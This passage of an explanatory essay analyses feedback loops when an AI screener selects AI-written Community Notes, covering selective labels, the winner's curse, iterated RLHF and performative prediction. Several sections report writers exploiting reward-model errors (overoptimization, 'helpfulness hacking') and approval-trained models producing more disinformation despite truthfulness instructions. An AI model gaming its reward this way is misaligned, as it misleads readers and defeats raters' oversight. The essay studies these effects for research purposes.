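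The two worst methods were retraining only on accepted applicants and a statistical correction that requires every applicant to have some chance of a loan. The correction failed completely. Valdrighi and colleagues' own method, which is designed for the worst case among rejected applicants, finished at a distance of 0.212 from the stable point. With a badly overestimated setting, it finished at 0.363, still closer than retraining only on accepted applicants. Training on the last three rounds of accepted applicants instead of one made almost no difference, because those rounds were missing much the same kinds of applicants.

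This simulation doesn't isolate the effect of selection as the proof does, because applicants' scores also change in response to the model. But the reference version included the same kind of response, so the missing outcomes are the likely reason for the accept-only method's poor result. Being farther from the stable point also doesn't always mean more error. In the runs with stronger responses, a method that filled in missing outcomes with its own predictions ended up farther from that point than the reference but had about as little error.

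### When a language model's generalization helps

A language model learns from features that many notes share, rather than keeping a separate estimate for each kind of note. Ratings of accepted notes therefore also change its predictions for rejected ones, which can correct a self-confirming criterion.

For example, suppose the screener predicts 20% approval for context notes because it wrongly subtracts 15 points when a note quotes an official document. Every context note quotes one, and so do half of the corrections. The screener initially predicts 27.5% approval for corrections with quotes and 42.5% for those without, which averages to the earlier 35%. Both groups pass and people approve 30% of each, so retraining removes the 15-point penalty. The prediction for context notes rises from 20% to 35%, they pass in the next round, and retraining on their ratings then raises the prediction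 to 40%.

New ratings can correct the penalty here because some notes with the wrongly penalized feature still pass. If the penalty were 20 points, the corrections with quotes would start at 25% and fail too, so the penalty would remain. It would also remain if it applied to something that only context notes do, such as opening with a concession. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the general point that if a model has no outcome data for a group, its predictions for that group are extrapolations, which may or may not be correct.

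Statisticians often use a model fitted to accepted cases to estimate the outcomes of rejected ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) gives a condition for this to work, which in effect requires accepted and rejected cases with the same features to have the same average outcome. That condition can't be checked for a threshold screener, because no accepted note has the same features as a rejected one.

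Features shared by corrections and context notes can also make the screener's error grow, even when every rating is accurate. Suppose that saying a post is "partly true" makes people like a correction less and a context note more. A screener retrained only on ratings of corrections learns correctly that the phrase lowers approval of corrections, but it also lowers its predictions for context notes that use the phrase. The proof of Proposition 3.1 uses an extreme case, in which a single feature has opposite effects on the ratings of the two kinds.

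*Connectionist simulation of attitude learning* (Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, 2003) tested generalization with a small neural network. The network had to accept good beans and reject bad ones based on their shape and number of speckles. Similar beans shared inputs, so what the network learned about one bean carried over to others like it. When it learned from every bean, it classified all 18 good and all 18 bad ones correctly. When it learned only from the beans it accepted, it still recognized 17.5 of the bad ones on average, but only 12.6 of the good ones. Most of the good beans it missed were in one of the three clusters of good beans.

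The network's average output for beans it had not seen in training also fell, from 0.53 to 0.42, below the 0.5 needed to accept a bean. So generalization didn't correct the error on the missed cluster, and it extended the negative bias to new beans. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook found similar patterns in people who played the bean game. Players learned the bad beans better than the good ones, and their negative attitudes carried over more strongly to new beans than their positive ones did. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports a related trap, in which people attend to only some of an object's features and so miss the information that would correct their mistake.

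A network with three hidden units is a weak stand-in for a modern language model, which has already learned a lot about how people read. The closest recent evidence is Lin, Dong and colleagues' *VHarness-SRSI* (2026), in which Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrote a program that answers questions about videos, using each version's score on a fixed set of questions to decide what to try next. In one run, a version that used more video frames got ten more questions right than the best version so far. In another run with the same settings, a similar change got ten fewer right than the best so far. The model then wrote in its notes that the number of frames was "MINED OUT", and the best version in that run never used more than 16.

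That early result hurt accuracy. Across 12 runs, the programs that later used more frames reached 67.6% accuracy on new questions, against 64.9% for the rest. The model built on about 77% of the versions that won their first test and only 8% of the others. Yet 37% of the dropped versions that Lin and colleagues tested on new questions did better than the version they had lost to. This loop differs from screening because each idea got one noisy test and nobody retrained the model. Still, a capable model gave up on good options too early despite its general knowledge.

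Asking the screener how confident it is is only of limited help. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar loop for AI systems in general, in which a cheap model decides which training problems or tool calls justify using an expensive one. They accept that this can't replace exploration when the cheap model is uncertain. But a screener can also be confidently wrong about notes it always rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that two sets of outcomes can agree on every accepted case and differ on the rejected ones, so ratings of accepted notes can't show how the screener generalized to rejected notes.

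A language model's prior knowledge may even cause it to score a good note below the threshold. For example, the models that Bang and colleagues tested exaggerated the gap between partisans. A model that does this can underrate a note that side A likes only a little more than side B does.

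## Accepted items: inflated scores and what new ratings correct

Ratings can expose a screener's mistakes about the notes it passes. These mistakes are more common than one would expect from its average accuracy, because the drafts with the highest predicted approval tend to be ones whose approval the screener has overestimated.

### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

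Suppose the true approval rates of a batch of drafts average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The screener's score for each draft is its true rate plus a random error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 0.10. If both follow a bell curve, the expected approval of a draft is

average + s² / (s² + e²) × (score − average),

where s is the standard deviation of the true rates and e that of the errors. Here the fraction is one half, so a draft that scores 0.50 has an expected approval of 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35.

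The screener is unbiased across the whole batch, but true rates of 0.50 are very rare. A score of 0.50 is therefore about nine times as likely to come from a draft with a true rate of 0.35 and an error of +0.15 as from a draft with a true rate of 0.50. A more accurate screener would inflate high scores less. The expected approval rate of a draft scored 0.50 would be 0.44 if the screener's errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 0.26 if the standard deviation were 0.20.

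The overestimate grows with the number of drafts the screener chooses from:

| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true approval of the winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Choosing from more drafts still helps, because the winner's true approval rises too. In this example, it rises by half as much as the score, and the rest of the score's gain is luck.

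*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows a gap of this kind for its simulated jury, which picks the best of 100 candidate notes. The notes tested all had predicted bridging scores above 0.40, but the scores calculated from participants' ratings averaged 0.32. The winner's curse may explain only part of the difference, because each note had only about five ratings, which also holds down its score. The participants were also paid, unlike the volunteers whose ratings trained the jury. In a follow-up test, people still preferred the jury's choices to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time.

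A simulated jury can also add some random error to the scores. If 100 jurors each have a 60% chance of approving any of 100 equally good drafts, and the system draws each rating at random, the top draft will get about 72 approvals rather than the expected 60. Using the predicted probabilities directly would avoid this error.

X's Community Writer submits a note in only about one attempt in six. In the example above, the top sixth of drafts by score would be overrated by 0.11 on average. The real figure for the Community Writer is unknown because Miller and colleagues don't compare the rejectors' predictions with the later ratings, though X has the data to do so.

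Human ratings show the overestimate in the first round, when drafts that scored 0.50 get 35% approval. Retraining can remove the error if the screener was overrating a feature that many drafts share. If each draft's error was different, retraining can only make the screener's scores less extreme. The scores then match the ratings better, but the ranking of the drafts stays the same, and the next batch has new errors.

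### A writer trained to please the screener

In the table, increasing the number of drafts from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.05 to the overestimate. Training the writing model on the screener's scores can add far more, because the writing model learns to produce whatever the screener overrates.

For example, a screener might be trained only on notes with one link or none. People approve notes with a link 5 percentage points more often, and the screener wrongly adds another 5 points for each further link. A writer trained on its scores will put five links in every note, for a predicted gain of 25 points and a real gain of 5. This error is systematic and affects every draft. But once people rate these notes, a screener retrained on the ratings can learn that five links are no better than one.

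The closest experiments on this kind of correction come from chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the actual quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

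Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the process for four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters as the gold standard. In each round, it judged pairs of the latest writer's answers to 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues then trained a much smaller reward model on these judgments, and a new writer on that model's scores.

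In the first round, the writer's gold-standard score collapsed once training had moved the writer far enough from its starting point. In later rounds the score held up much better, and the gap between the small model's scores and the gold-standard scores shrank. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of running the loop. Training the reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the newest, although with larger reward models it worked almost as well as training on the judgments from all rounds. Restarting the writer from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. A writer that continued from its previous version overoptimized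 again in the second round and never recovered.

The example with links suggests why pooling helps. Once every new note has five links, only the older ratings can show whether one link would do just as well.

Old data can also slow the correction. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed a bias through five rounds of retraining on pooled data, with GPT-4.1 judging the new answers. Training amplified the bias about as much in the second and third rounds as in the first, probably because the older, biased judgments outweighed the new ones. The amplification weakened in the fourth round and was small by the fifth, but answer quality also improved less.

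Retraining sometimes makes a screener's errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a writer can exploit a reward model's errors in ways that retraining then reinforces. In the paper's small simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A screener that can only add a fixed number of points per link has this weakness. After learning that five links add 5 points, it gives each link one point and still favors a sixth. The simulated reward model also learned from only the 50 latest samples, which may have added to the problem.

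One proposed remedy uses how a draft's score changes between two versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the old score was probably too high and the new one may be too, so the method lowers it further. In a test with a small language model, the method won 54.6% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

Much of this should apply to screeners. Ratings of the writer's current output correct overestimates where they do the most damage, and keeping older ratings in the training data helps the screener retain what it learned before. Some overestimation will remain.

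But Wolf and colleagues' results also depend on conditions that don't hold for a screener. They didn't filter the writer's answers before judging them, so answers the reward model underrated could still appear in the data. Their gold-standard rater had one fixed set of standards, and it couldn't be wrong because its judgments defined quality. A bridging score, by contrast, depends on disagreement between people and may be based on only ten ratings.

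### Why confirmation needs fresh data

The winner's curse also applies when developers choose between versions of the screener. If developers try several prompts, thresholds or training sets and keep the version that best matches a set of human ratings, its accuracy on those ratings will look too high, just as the top draft's score does.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in a similar process. A language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, tested them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then measured the real gain on 600 other questions.

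Changes accepted in the first round looked better than they were by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256. A statistical model of the winner's curse predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. The predictions matched only on average, and were several points off for some tasks.

The error built up as the loops reused the same questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. Most of the changes proposed after the first round were harmful, and some of them passed the small tests. If a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the change passes about one time in six. When it passes, it appears to raise accuracy by 2.6 points on average.

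Established tools have the same problem. With 16 test questions, the prompt optimizer GEPA showed a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' queries, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

Fresh data correct the inflated score because they weren't used to choose the winner, so the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Is Not Learning*, checked this in two systems that select their own training targets from a model's responses. Support for a chosen target was higher among the responses used to choose it than among new ones, by 8.6 points in one system and 4.1 in the other. For targets fixed in advance, the difference was close to zero.

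Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often bad candidates slip through. Suppose a developer tests K versions on the same m ratings. The chance that any version that is really no better than the current one appears to beat it by more than β is at most

K × exp(−mβ² / 2σ²),

where σ measures the noise in a single rating. If the developer confirms the winner on m fresh ratings instead, the factor K disappears. With 100 versions, 400 ratings, a margin of 0.10 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 3.4% for reused ratings and 0.03% for fresh ones.

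In Hu and Tang's loops, testing on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But confirming gains on separate questions didn't lead to better final versions. When the loops selected on half the test questions and confirmed on the other half, their final versions were 1.6 points worse on average, which could be chance. Splitting a small test set leaves less data for finding the best version.

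Ratings of newly passed notes are fresh evidence about the screener that passed them, because people rated the notes after the screener chose them. Once developers use those ratings to pick the next version, they need ratings from a later round to test that version. Even the later ratings cover only notes that a screener let through.

### Errors that raters share

Human ratings can't correct a screener's mistake if the raters make the same one. Li and colleagues warned that language models trained to maximize helpfulness scores could become very good at writing persuasive but inaccurate notes, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking".

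Suppose people approve 30% of plain, accurate notes and 45% of polished notes that misstate their sources. A screener that starts by predicting 30% for both will learn from the ratings to favor the polished ones. Each round of retraining makes it better at predicting approval and worse at selecting accurate notes. Fresh ratings would confirm its predictions, because the new raters would be misled too. The bridging score doesn't help if both sides make the same mistake.

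It is unclear how often raters approve inaccurate notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to check whether health notes that raters had found Helpful cited relevant sources, represented them correctly and helped readers. Only 73% passed, and Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. But Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The two figures are compatible, since an accurate note can still fail the check of its sources or usefulness. The language models may also have misjudged some notes.

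Both studies used notes from before AI writers joined the programme, so they don't show what happens when a writer is trained on approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by training two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts preferred by simulated readers. Although the models were told to stay truthful, harmful content, such as disinformation or misleading product claims, became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

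Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Misleading claims in that model's descriptions had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of what people liked was probably harmless. But if developers retrained on those preferences, they would reward the model that made misleading claims slightly more often.

More capable writers could make shared errors more common. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered questions while a person or a language model argued for the right or the wrong answer. Language models helped people more than human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and misled them more when arguing for the wrong one. The odds of a correct answer were about 4.6 times as high when a language model argued for the right answer as when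 it argued for the wrong one, compared with about 2.5 times for human persuaders.

Correcting shared errors requires evidence that doesn't come from ratings, such as the Community Writer's check that a cited page shows the same image as the post. Wu and colleagues require a note to represent its sources correctly before their system evaluates whether it is helpful. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters more help, for instance by having one AI system attack a note's sources and reasoning while another defends them. If raters then spotted more errors, their ratings would also train the screener to reject notes with similar errors.

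## When screening changes how people rate

The examples so far have assumed that screening doesn't change raters' tastes. But screening might change how people rate, or who rates, and then the new ratings partly reflect the screener's influence. This is a performative effect, in which a prediction, or an action based on it, changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

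Raters on Community Notes don't see a screener's scores, so the scores can affect them only through the notes they see or through rules about whose ratings count.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters, θ. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of the data when θ is in use. For a screener, those data are the notes people see and the ratings they give. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

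Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization:

θ_next = the θ′ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ′) on data z from D(θ).

The loss ℓ measures how badly a model predicts one data point, such as a note and its rating. A stable point, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it would produce.

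An example adapted from the paper shows that these can be different models. Let x be 1 for notes with a link and −1 for notes without one. The model predicts an approval rate of 0.5 + θx, and the actual rate is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. The first 0.2 is people's own preference for links, and the second is how strongly the model influences them. Retraining gives θ_next = 0.2 + 0.2θ, so a model that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, and settles at 0.25. It then correctly predicts that people will approve 75% of notes with links.

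The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error, has θ = 0.33. It predicts 83% approval for notes with links, although people approve only 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes people's ratings more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who cared only about prediction error would have a reason to push raters towards extremes.

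Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is below 1, where:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
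- β is the smoothness of the loss. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in a data point.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A higher γ means a sharper minimum, so a change in the data moves the best model less.

After one retraining, any two models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance to the stable point at least halves each round, and after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of what it was. The stable and optimal models are also close together when influence is weak, because the maximum distance between them is proportional to ε/γ.

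For each of these conditions, Perdomo and colleagues found a case where the condition fails and retraining never settles. In their simplest example of an endless cycle, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A hard screening threshold can cause a similar jump in the data. If many similar notes score close to the threshold, a tiny change in the model can determine whether raters see all of them or none, so ε cannot be small. The theorem also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. But raters remember what they have seen, so someone who has spent months with a strict screener may rate differently from a newcomer.

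### Strong feedback and the stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the model's influence is strong. Part of each outcome doesn't depend on the model, and this part is the stable signal, f\*. It could be the quality of a note. When the screener predicts f for some kind of note, the average rating is

αf\* + βf,

where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. This β is unrelated to the smoothness in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem.

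Retraining chooses the prediction with the lowest squared error plus a penalty of δ times the prediction squared. Adding such a penalty is called regularization. If the average rating is m, the new prediction a minimizes

(a − m)² + δa².

The slope, 2(a − m) + 2δa, is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Putting in αf\* + βf for m gives Hardt's update:

f_next = (αf\* + βf) / (1 + δ).

At a fixed point, f_next equals f, so

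f = αf\* / (1 + δ − β).

Each round multiplies the distance to this point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining settles if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. If αf\* is 0.2, β is 0.5 and there is no penalty, the prediction settles at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, twice what it would be without feedback.

With β = 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions would grow every round, though a real approval rate would stop at 100%. A penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the predictions settle earlier, at 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. Developers normally use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. Hardt's derivation assumes unlimited data, so there is no noise to fit, and the penalty only weakens the feedback.

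The settled prediction differs from the stable signal, but if α and β are the same for every kind of note, all the signals are multiplied by the same number. That number must be positive for retraining to settle under positive feedback, so the ranking by quality survives. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, where retraining eventually settles on quality. But with β = 0.9 and no penalty, the error shrinks by only a tenth each round, so removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly retraining.

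The result also requires common support, which means that the model may change how often people rate each kind of note, but every kind must still get some ratings. If a kind makes up a share w of the ratings, its term in the training objective is multiplied by w, and the best prediction for that kind stays the same as long as w is above zero. When w is zero, as it is for every kind that a hard threshold rejects, the term disappears and the ratings provide no information about that kind.

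Regularization can cause a screener to reject a kind of note even without feedback. Suppose people approve 30% of these notes and the screener's threshold is 25%. With δ = 0.5, the predicted approval rate falls to 0.3/1.5 = 20%, so the screener stops passing them. Developers who add a penalty would have to lower the threshold to compensate.

### Feedback that differs between kinds of note

Feedback can reverse a ranking even if people rate every kind of note. Suppose some notes open with a stock phrase that people come to trust as they see more of it, while others open with the evidence. The stock openings have a stable signal of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.5. The evidence-first notes have a signal of 0.3 and no feedback. The screener starts with the correct signals and uses no penalty.

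| Retrainings | Prediction for stock openings | Prediction for evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Many | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Hardt's formula for this case is s/(1 − β), where s is the stable part of the rating. Both s and β can differ between kinds. The feedback doubles the score of the stock openings, which overtake the better notes at the second retraining.

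Whether this is an error depends on what the screener is for. People do approve 40% of the stock openings once they are used to them, so a developer who wants approval should prefer these notes. But a developer who uses approval to find better notes should not, because half of that 40% comes from the screener's influence. Comparing predictions with ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, since they match exactly at the end.

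Feedback can also be negative, for instance if people tire of a style. With a signal of 0.3 and β = −0.5, the prediction falls from 0.30 to 0.15, rises to 0.225, and eventually settles at 0.20. But a screener with a threshold of 0.18 would reject these notes as soon as the prediction fell to 0.15. Nobody would rate them again, so the prediction would never recover, even though it would have settled above the threshold with continued ratings.

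### Estimating the feedback from two retrainings

Hardt shows that two successive retrainings are enough to separate the feedback from the stable signal. Call the predictions f₀, f₁ and f₂, and let

b = (f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ − f₀).

Then β = (1 + δ)b, and the stable part of the rating is (1 + δ)(f₁ − bf₀). For the stock openings, the predictions go from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.35. The second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and the stable part is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. A developer could calculate this separately for each kind of note, before the predictions settle.

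The method works only if the predictions change. For the evidence-first notes, both changes are zero, so b is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The method also fails for any kind of note that people have stopped rating.

A harder problem is that raters' tastes can change for other reasons. Suppose there is no feedback, but an election makes people like the stock openings more, so approval is 0.30 in one round and 0.35 in the next. The predictions would again be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, so the formula would again give a feedback strength of 0.5. Hardt points out that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when the signal or its influence changes over time, unless there is other information about those changes.

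If 500 people rated stock openings in each round, the estimate of β would have a standard error of about 0.3, so a true value of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from zero. More rounds would reduce the error but leave more time for tastes to change.

### Routes from the screener to the ratings

Knowing how screening might affect ratings helps us estimate the sign of β for a real screener. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes both self-confirming and self-defeating predictions. A model's prediction that a patient will die may cause the death if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment, whereas a patient predicted to return to hospital may stay well if the hospital responds with extra care.

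The equivalent for a screener is whether its selections raise or lower people's ratings of the notes it favors. This can happen in at least four ways, with different amounts of evidence for each.

| Route | Evidence | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| People come to like the kinds of note they often see | Conjectured | Self-reinforcing |
| People judge notes against the other notes they see | Measured in laboratory tasks, conjectured for notes | Self-correcting, but feedback on accuracy can reverse it |
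| Volunteers leave | Measured for note writers, conjectured as an effect of screening | Self-reinforcing if those who dislike the selected notes leave |
| Community Notes drops raters who often disagree with final outcomes | Documented and simulated, but its interaction with a screener is conjectured | Self-reinforcing |

### Familiarity and drifting interests

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model the first route in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They assume, rather than measure, that people's interests respond to what a system shows them. In their leading example, a user's interest in an item rises when they click on it and falls when they see it without clicking.

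The distance between a user's current interests, μ_t, and their starting interests, μ₀, is the square root of the summed squared changes across all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given limit at some point, even if it later shrinks. They are strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given limit. In practice, the user becomes almost certain to click on some items or to ignore them.

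For weak degeneracy, it is roughly enough that interest always has a chance of rising when it is above some level and of falling when it is below. If the changes in interest are also limited in size and, at the extremes, push it further outwards on average, the degeneracy is strong.

An accurate model can speed up the drift. It picks the items the user likes most, and clicking on them makes the user like them more. A less accurate model sometimes shows other items. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interests changed much faster with a model that knew them exactly than with random choices, and two methods that learned from clicks were in between. Every method except random choice soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

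But errors can also speed up the drift. Adding a little random noise to the exact model made interests change faster, because it helped the system find items that clicks reinforced more strongly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

Jiang and colleagues favor two remedies, to keep exploring at random and to add new items at least in proportion to time, so that the system never has to show any item more than a limited number of times. New items only help if the system shows them. In the simulations, a growing pool stopped the drift under random choice but not under the exact model, which kept choosing the items it scored highest.

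Every draft is new, so a screener's pool of texts grows by itself. But an "item" in this model can be a whole category. If raters become familiar with a style rather than a single text, a thousand new notes with the same stock opening are like one item shown a thousand times. The model also treats users and items as independent and has only one user, whereas a bridging score depends on how groups of people differ. It is therefore better evidence that accuracy doesn't protect against this kind of drift than that note raters actually drift.

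### Shifting standards

Experiments suggest that people's standards depend on what they have been seeing. In Levari, Gilbert and colleagues' *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), people judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

The effect persisted when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were paid to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue. In the study most like note rating, people read 240 research proposals and decided which to allow. As unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

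A screener that removes bad notes could have the same effect. Raters would see fewer clearly unhelpful notes and might start to call mediocre ones unhelpful. The notes that pass would then get lower ratings, and the retrained screener would score them lower. This route is self-correcting in the sense that β is negative.

With a fixed threshold, rising standards could still make the screener more and more selective. Suppose the screener passes only notes with at least a 25% predicted chance of approval, and people approve 30% of one kind of note. If they become stricter and approve only 24%, the retrained screener will reject that kind. The weakest remaining notes are then somewhat better, so people's standards may rise again, and another kind may fall below the threshold. A screener that passed a fixed number of top-ranked notes would avoid this if people became equally strict about every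 kind.

Feedback on accuracy can reverse the shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without feedback after each answer. When blue became rare, people without feedback called more dots blue, as before, but people with feedback called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they rarely answer "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that many of their "blue" answers are wrong.

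Raters on Community Notes are somewhere in between. They can find out a note's final status, but only later, and that status comes from other raters whose standards may also have shifted. If the status works like the feedback in the experiment, raters would become less willing to call a doubtful note unhelpful when unhelpful notes are rare. Ratings would then rise, and the effect would be self-reinforcing.

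Later work makes a large effect of the original kind look less likely. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, there was little or no change in either direction. Their review of other studies also found that the expanding standard was the weaker and less consistent of the two effects.

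Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite evidence that the expansion shrinks or disappears if the rare category comes to include more extreme examples. On Community Notes, people still see plenty of bad notes written by other people and not screened, which probably limits the shift.

Simulated raters may not predict these changes. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, and it shifted towards the common category, the opposite of what people do without feedback. A modern language model is far more capable, but there is no particular reason to expect a screener trained to match past ratings to predict how its own use will change people's standards. To detect such a change, developers could ask people to rate comparable notes before and after the screener becomes stricter.

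### Volunteers who leave

Ratings can also change because some raters leave, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 100 people on side B rate a certain kind of note, and 50 of them approve. If 20 of those who disapprove tire of these notes and leave, side B's approval rises to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The bridging score may rise as well, and the screener will pass more of these notes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related pattern, the sampling feedback loop, in which a group's share of the data shrinks each round and, in extreme cases, the group disappears.

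Nobody has shown that this is happening on Community Notes. The best data on departures are about people who write notes rather than those who rate them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) counts around 40,000 people who write notes in a typical month, against 605,000 who write or rate. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

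Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues analyzed 134,525 first notes to test whether the many notes that never appear explain this, and found no clear benefit from being published. They compared new writers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 needed for publication with those whose first note scored just below it. Mostly luck decides which notes appear when scores are this close to the threshold, so a difference in later writing would suggest that publication matters.

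This result may not apply to raters, who could have different reasons to stay. A screener might even help keep them, if people enjoy rating good notes or seeing a note they approved appear. The feedback loop depends less on how many raters leave than on whether those who dislike the screener's choices leave more often than others.

### The filter on raters

Community Notes also excludes some people's ratings. X's guide to *contributor scores* describes a Rater Helpfulness Score, which measures how often a person's ratings match the final status of notes that became Helpful or Not Helpful, with a heavy extra penalty for certain mistakes. Only some ratings count, to stop people from improving their scores by rating old notes whose status is already clear. According to *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, the algorithm first scores all the notes, then drops the raters who agreed poorly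 with the results and scores the notes again without them.

The filter is meant to remove careless or hostile raters, but it relies on the first set of results being mostly right. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested this with 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom voted down every note they thought was helpful. The filter worked when there were few of these raters. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter could no longer identify them, and every note published in the simulation was unhelpful.

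A screener could shift the consensus without any bad faith. Suppose a group of people, drawn from both sides, dislikes blunt corrections but likes notes that concede part of a post's claim. Their ratings match the final status of 50% of the blunt notes and 90% of the conceding ones. If they rate equal numbers of both, their ratings match 70% of the time. If a screener passes only blunt notes, that falls to 50%, even though their tastes haven't changed.

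If that puts them below the filter's limit, their ratings stop counting. Approval of blunt notes then rises, which appears to confirm the screener's choice. The damage could continue even after the developers let some conceding notes through, because the people most likely to approve those notes would not affect the score until they had rebuilt their records.

The effect should be weaker on Community Notes than in this example, because most proposed notes there don't come from the Community Writer, so raters have many other chances to agree with the final outcome. X could check for the problem by counting the people who fall below the limit only because of their ratings of the Community Writer's notes, and seeing whether they share a preference for a kind of note that it rarely submits.

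## How the range of framings narrows

A framing is the approach a text takes to its subject, such as denying a claim or adding missing context. A screener can change which framings get written as well as which ones people rate. When developers train a writing model on the notes that pass the screener, the model writes more notes in the framings that pass most often, and the other framings gradually disappear. This could happen on Community Notes, because X trains CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two writing models, on what people have found helpful.

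### Three framings over many rounds

Suppose a writer uses three framings equally often: denying the post's claim, conceding part of it, and adding missing context. Denials pass 30% of the time, concessions 33% and context notes 36%. Of 333 drafts of each kind, about 100 denials, 110 concessions and 120 context notes pass. The developers train the next version of the writer on these 330 notes, so it writes context notes 36.4% of the time instead of 33.3%.

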